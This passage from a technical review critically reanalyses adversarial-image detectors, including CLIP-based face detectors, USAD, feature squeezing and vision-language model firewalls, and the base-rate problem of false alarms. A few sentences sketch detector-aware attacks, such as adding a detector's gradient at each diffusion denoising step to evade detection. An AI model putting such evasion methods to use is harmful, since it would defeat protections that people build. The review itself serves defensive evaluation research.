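### Newer detectors, mostly tested on noise

Papers from 2025 and 2026 report excellent detection results, but on attacks that limit pixel changes. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted CLIP to separate clean faces from adversarial ones. All eight attacks they tested use the victim model's gradient to add noise, although they call the method universal and suggest that CLIP's features hold up against diffusion-based attacks. Accuracy was 99.87% on seven of the attacks and 99.80% on the eighth, TIPIM.

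These figures are less impressive than they seem. A second published score, which gives clean and adversarial images equal weight, is slightly lower, at 99.51%. A rough calculation from the two scores implies that about 93% of the test images were adversarial. After training only on FGSM, the detector was 94.5% accurate on TIPIM, hardly better than flagging every image. This fits the finding in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) that a detector trained on one attack generalises to similar and weaker ones, since a diffusion edit is unlikely to be similar to FGSM.

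In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) test batches instead of single images. They compare the spread of the victim model's features on a batch of incoming images with the spread on a clean reference set. They also add random noise to each image and compare how much its features change. They set the threshold with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the two sets together, to keep false alarms at 5%.

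With noise limited to 4/255, USAD flagged every batch of ten attacked CIFAR-10 images. It is much weaker when only a small share of a batch is adversarial. In a separate test with noise of up to 8/255, it flagged 65% of batches in which five of 50 images were adversarial. It flagged 6.7% of batches in which ten of 1,000 were adversarial, barely more than the intended false-alarm rate.

Zhou and colleagues say explicitly that their test checks whether two sets of images differ, not whether anyone attacked them. To see how much this matters, they ran the two parts of USAD on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10. One part flagged 7.8% of the clean batches and the other 9.8%, instead of the expected 5%. Attacked batches were still easy to tell apart from these. Since new photographs can nearly double the false-alarm rate, benign diffusion images might raise it further,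 but the paper doesn't test any.

An attacker who knows about the detector can also attack it directly. Wang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, with noise limited to 4/255, and still got AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.92 for Perturbation Forgery. Zhou and colleagues used a different attack that optimised each image to fool both the classifier and the detector while keeping the change small. Perturbation Forgery caught none of these images, while USAD flagged 44.8% of batches of 50. Zhou and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and batch rates aren't directly comparable with single-image rates. Still, 0% is hard to reconcile with an AUROC above 0.9 unless the first attack was too weak. A diffusion attack could do the same by adding the detector's gradient to the victim classifier's at each denoising step.

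### Detection is different from defence

For models that take both images and text, *VALD* (2026) distinguishes detectors, which check whether an input has been attacked, from defences, which try to preserve or restore the right output. A detector can succeed where a defence fails. For example, if squeezing a picture of a mushroom changes the victim model's answer from "snail" to "stone", the answer is still wrong, but a detector that compares the two answers could flag the picture.

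Feature squeezing can do either job, which makes results easy to misread. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that its inventors did not consider it a reliable defence by itself and so concentrated on detection. Dai and colleagues used it as a defence. These are the attack success rates they report after reducing the images' colour depth:

| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | After bit-depth reduction |
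| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack (noise) | 95.1% | 19.8% |
| GAN attack on BigGAN | 96.8% | 13.1% |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 11.4% |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 20.1% |
| AdvDiff | 99.8% | 15.8% |
| AdvDiff with any wrong label | 99.5% | 52.6% |

The classifier still got 15.8% of AdvDiff's images wrong. This figure does not measure how many a detector caught or missed.

The table does contain a hint about detection, though. If the simplified images went to the same ResNet-50, then at least 84% of AdvDiff's images changed from a wrong label to the right one. Feature squeezing raises an alarm when the prediction changes a lot, so it might have flagged many of them. For the version that accepts any wrong label, the minimum is only about 47%. Ordinary noise survived this defence more often than the standard version of AdvDiff did, which is somewhat at odds with the paper's argument that current defences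 struggle with generated attacks because they assume small changes to photographs.

To turn this into a detection result, Dai and colleagues would have needed to set a threshold, measure a false-alarm rate, and squeeze the generator's benign images for comparison.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of clean images, and that one image in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 1,000 images, it catches 0.95 attacks on average and flags $999 \times 0.05 \approx 50$ clean images. The share of alarms that are correct is

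$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 49.95} \approx 1.9\%$$

so about 98% of alarms are false. Zhou and colleagues give nearly the same example, and conclude that the false-alarm rate has to be well below the share of attacks.

Test sets usually hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic would. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sensibly sets its threshold on clean images, aiming for 2% false alarms. But it then measures precision, the share of alarms that are correct, on a test set that is half attacks. If the detector caught 95% of attacks, precision would be 98% on that test set but 4.5% if one image in 1,000 were an attack. The published scores of the CLIP detector for faces imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.8%, so at the same attack rate of one in 1,000, only about one alarm in 19 would be correct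 even if it caught every attack.

Sending flagged images to a second detector would help if the two made independent mistakes. With the same 95% and 5% rates for both, about 27% of the images flagged twice would be real attacks. But two detectors that both respond to traces of a diffusion model would flag the same harmless images, so the second would add little.

A stricter threshold would also catch fewer attacks. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, if Perturbation Forgery's false alarms were reduced to 0.1% of photographs, it would catch only about 14% of DiffAttack's images. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, about one alarm in eight would be correct.
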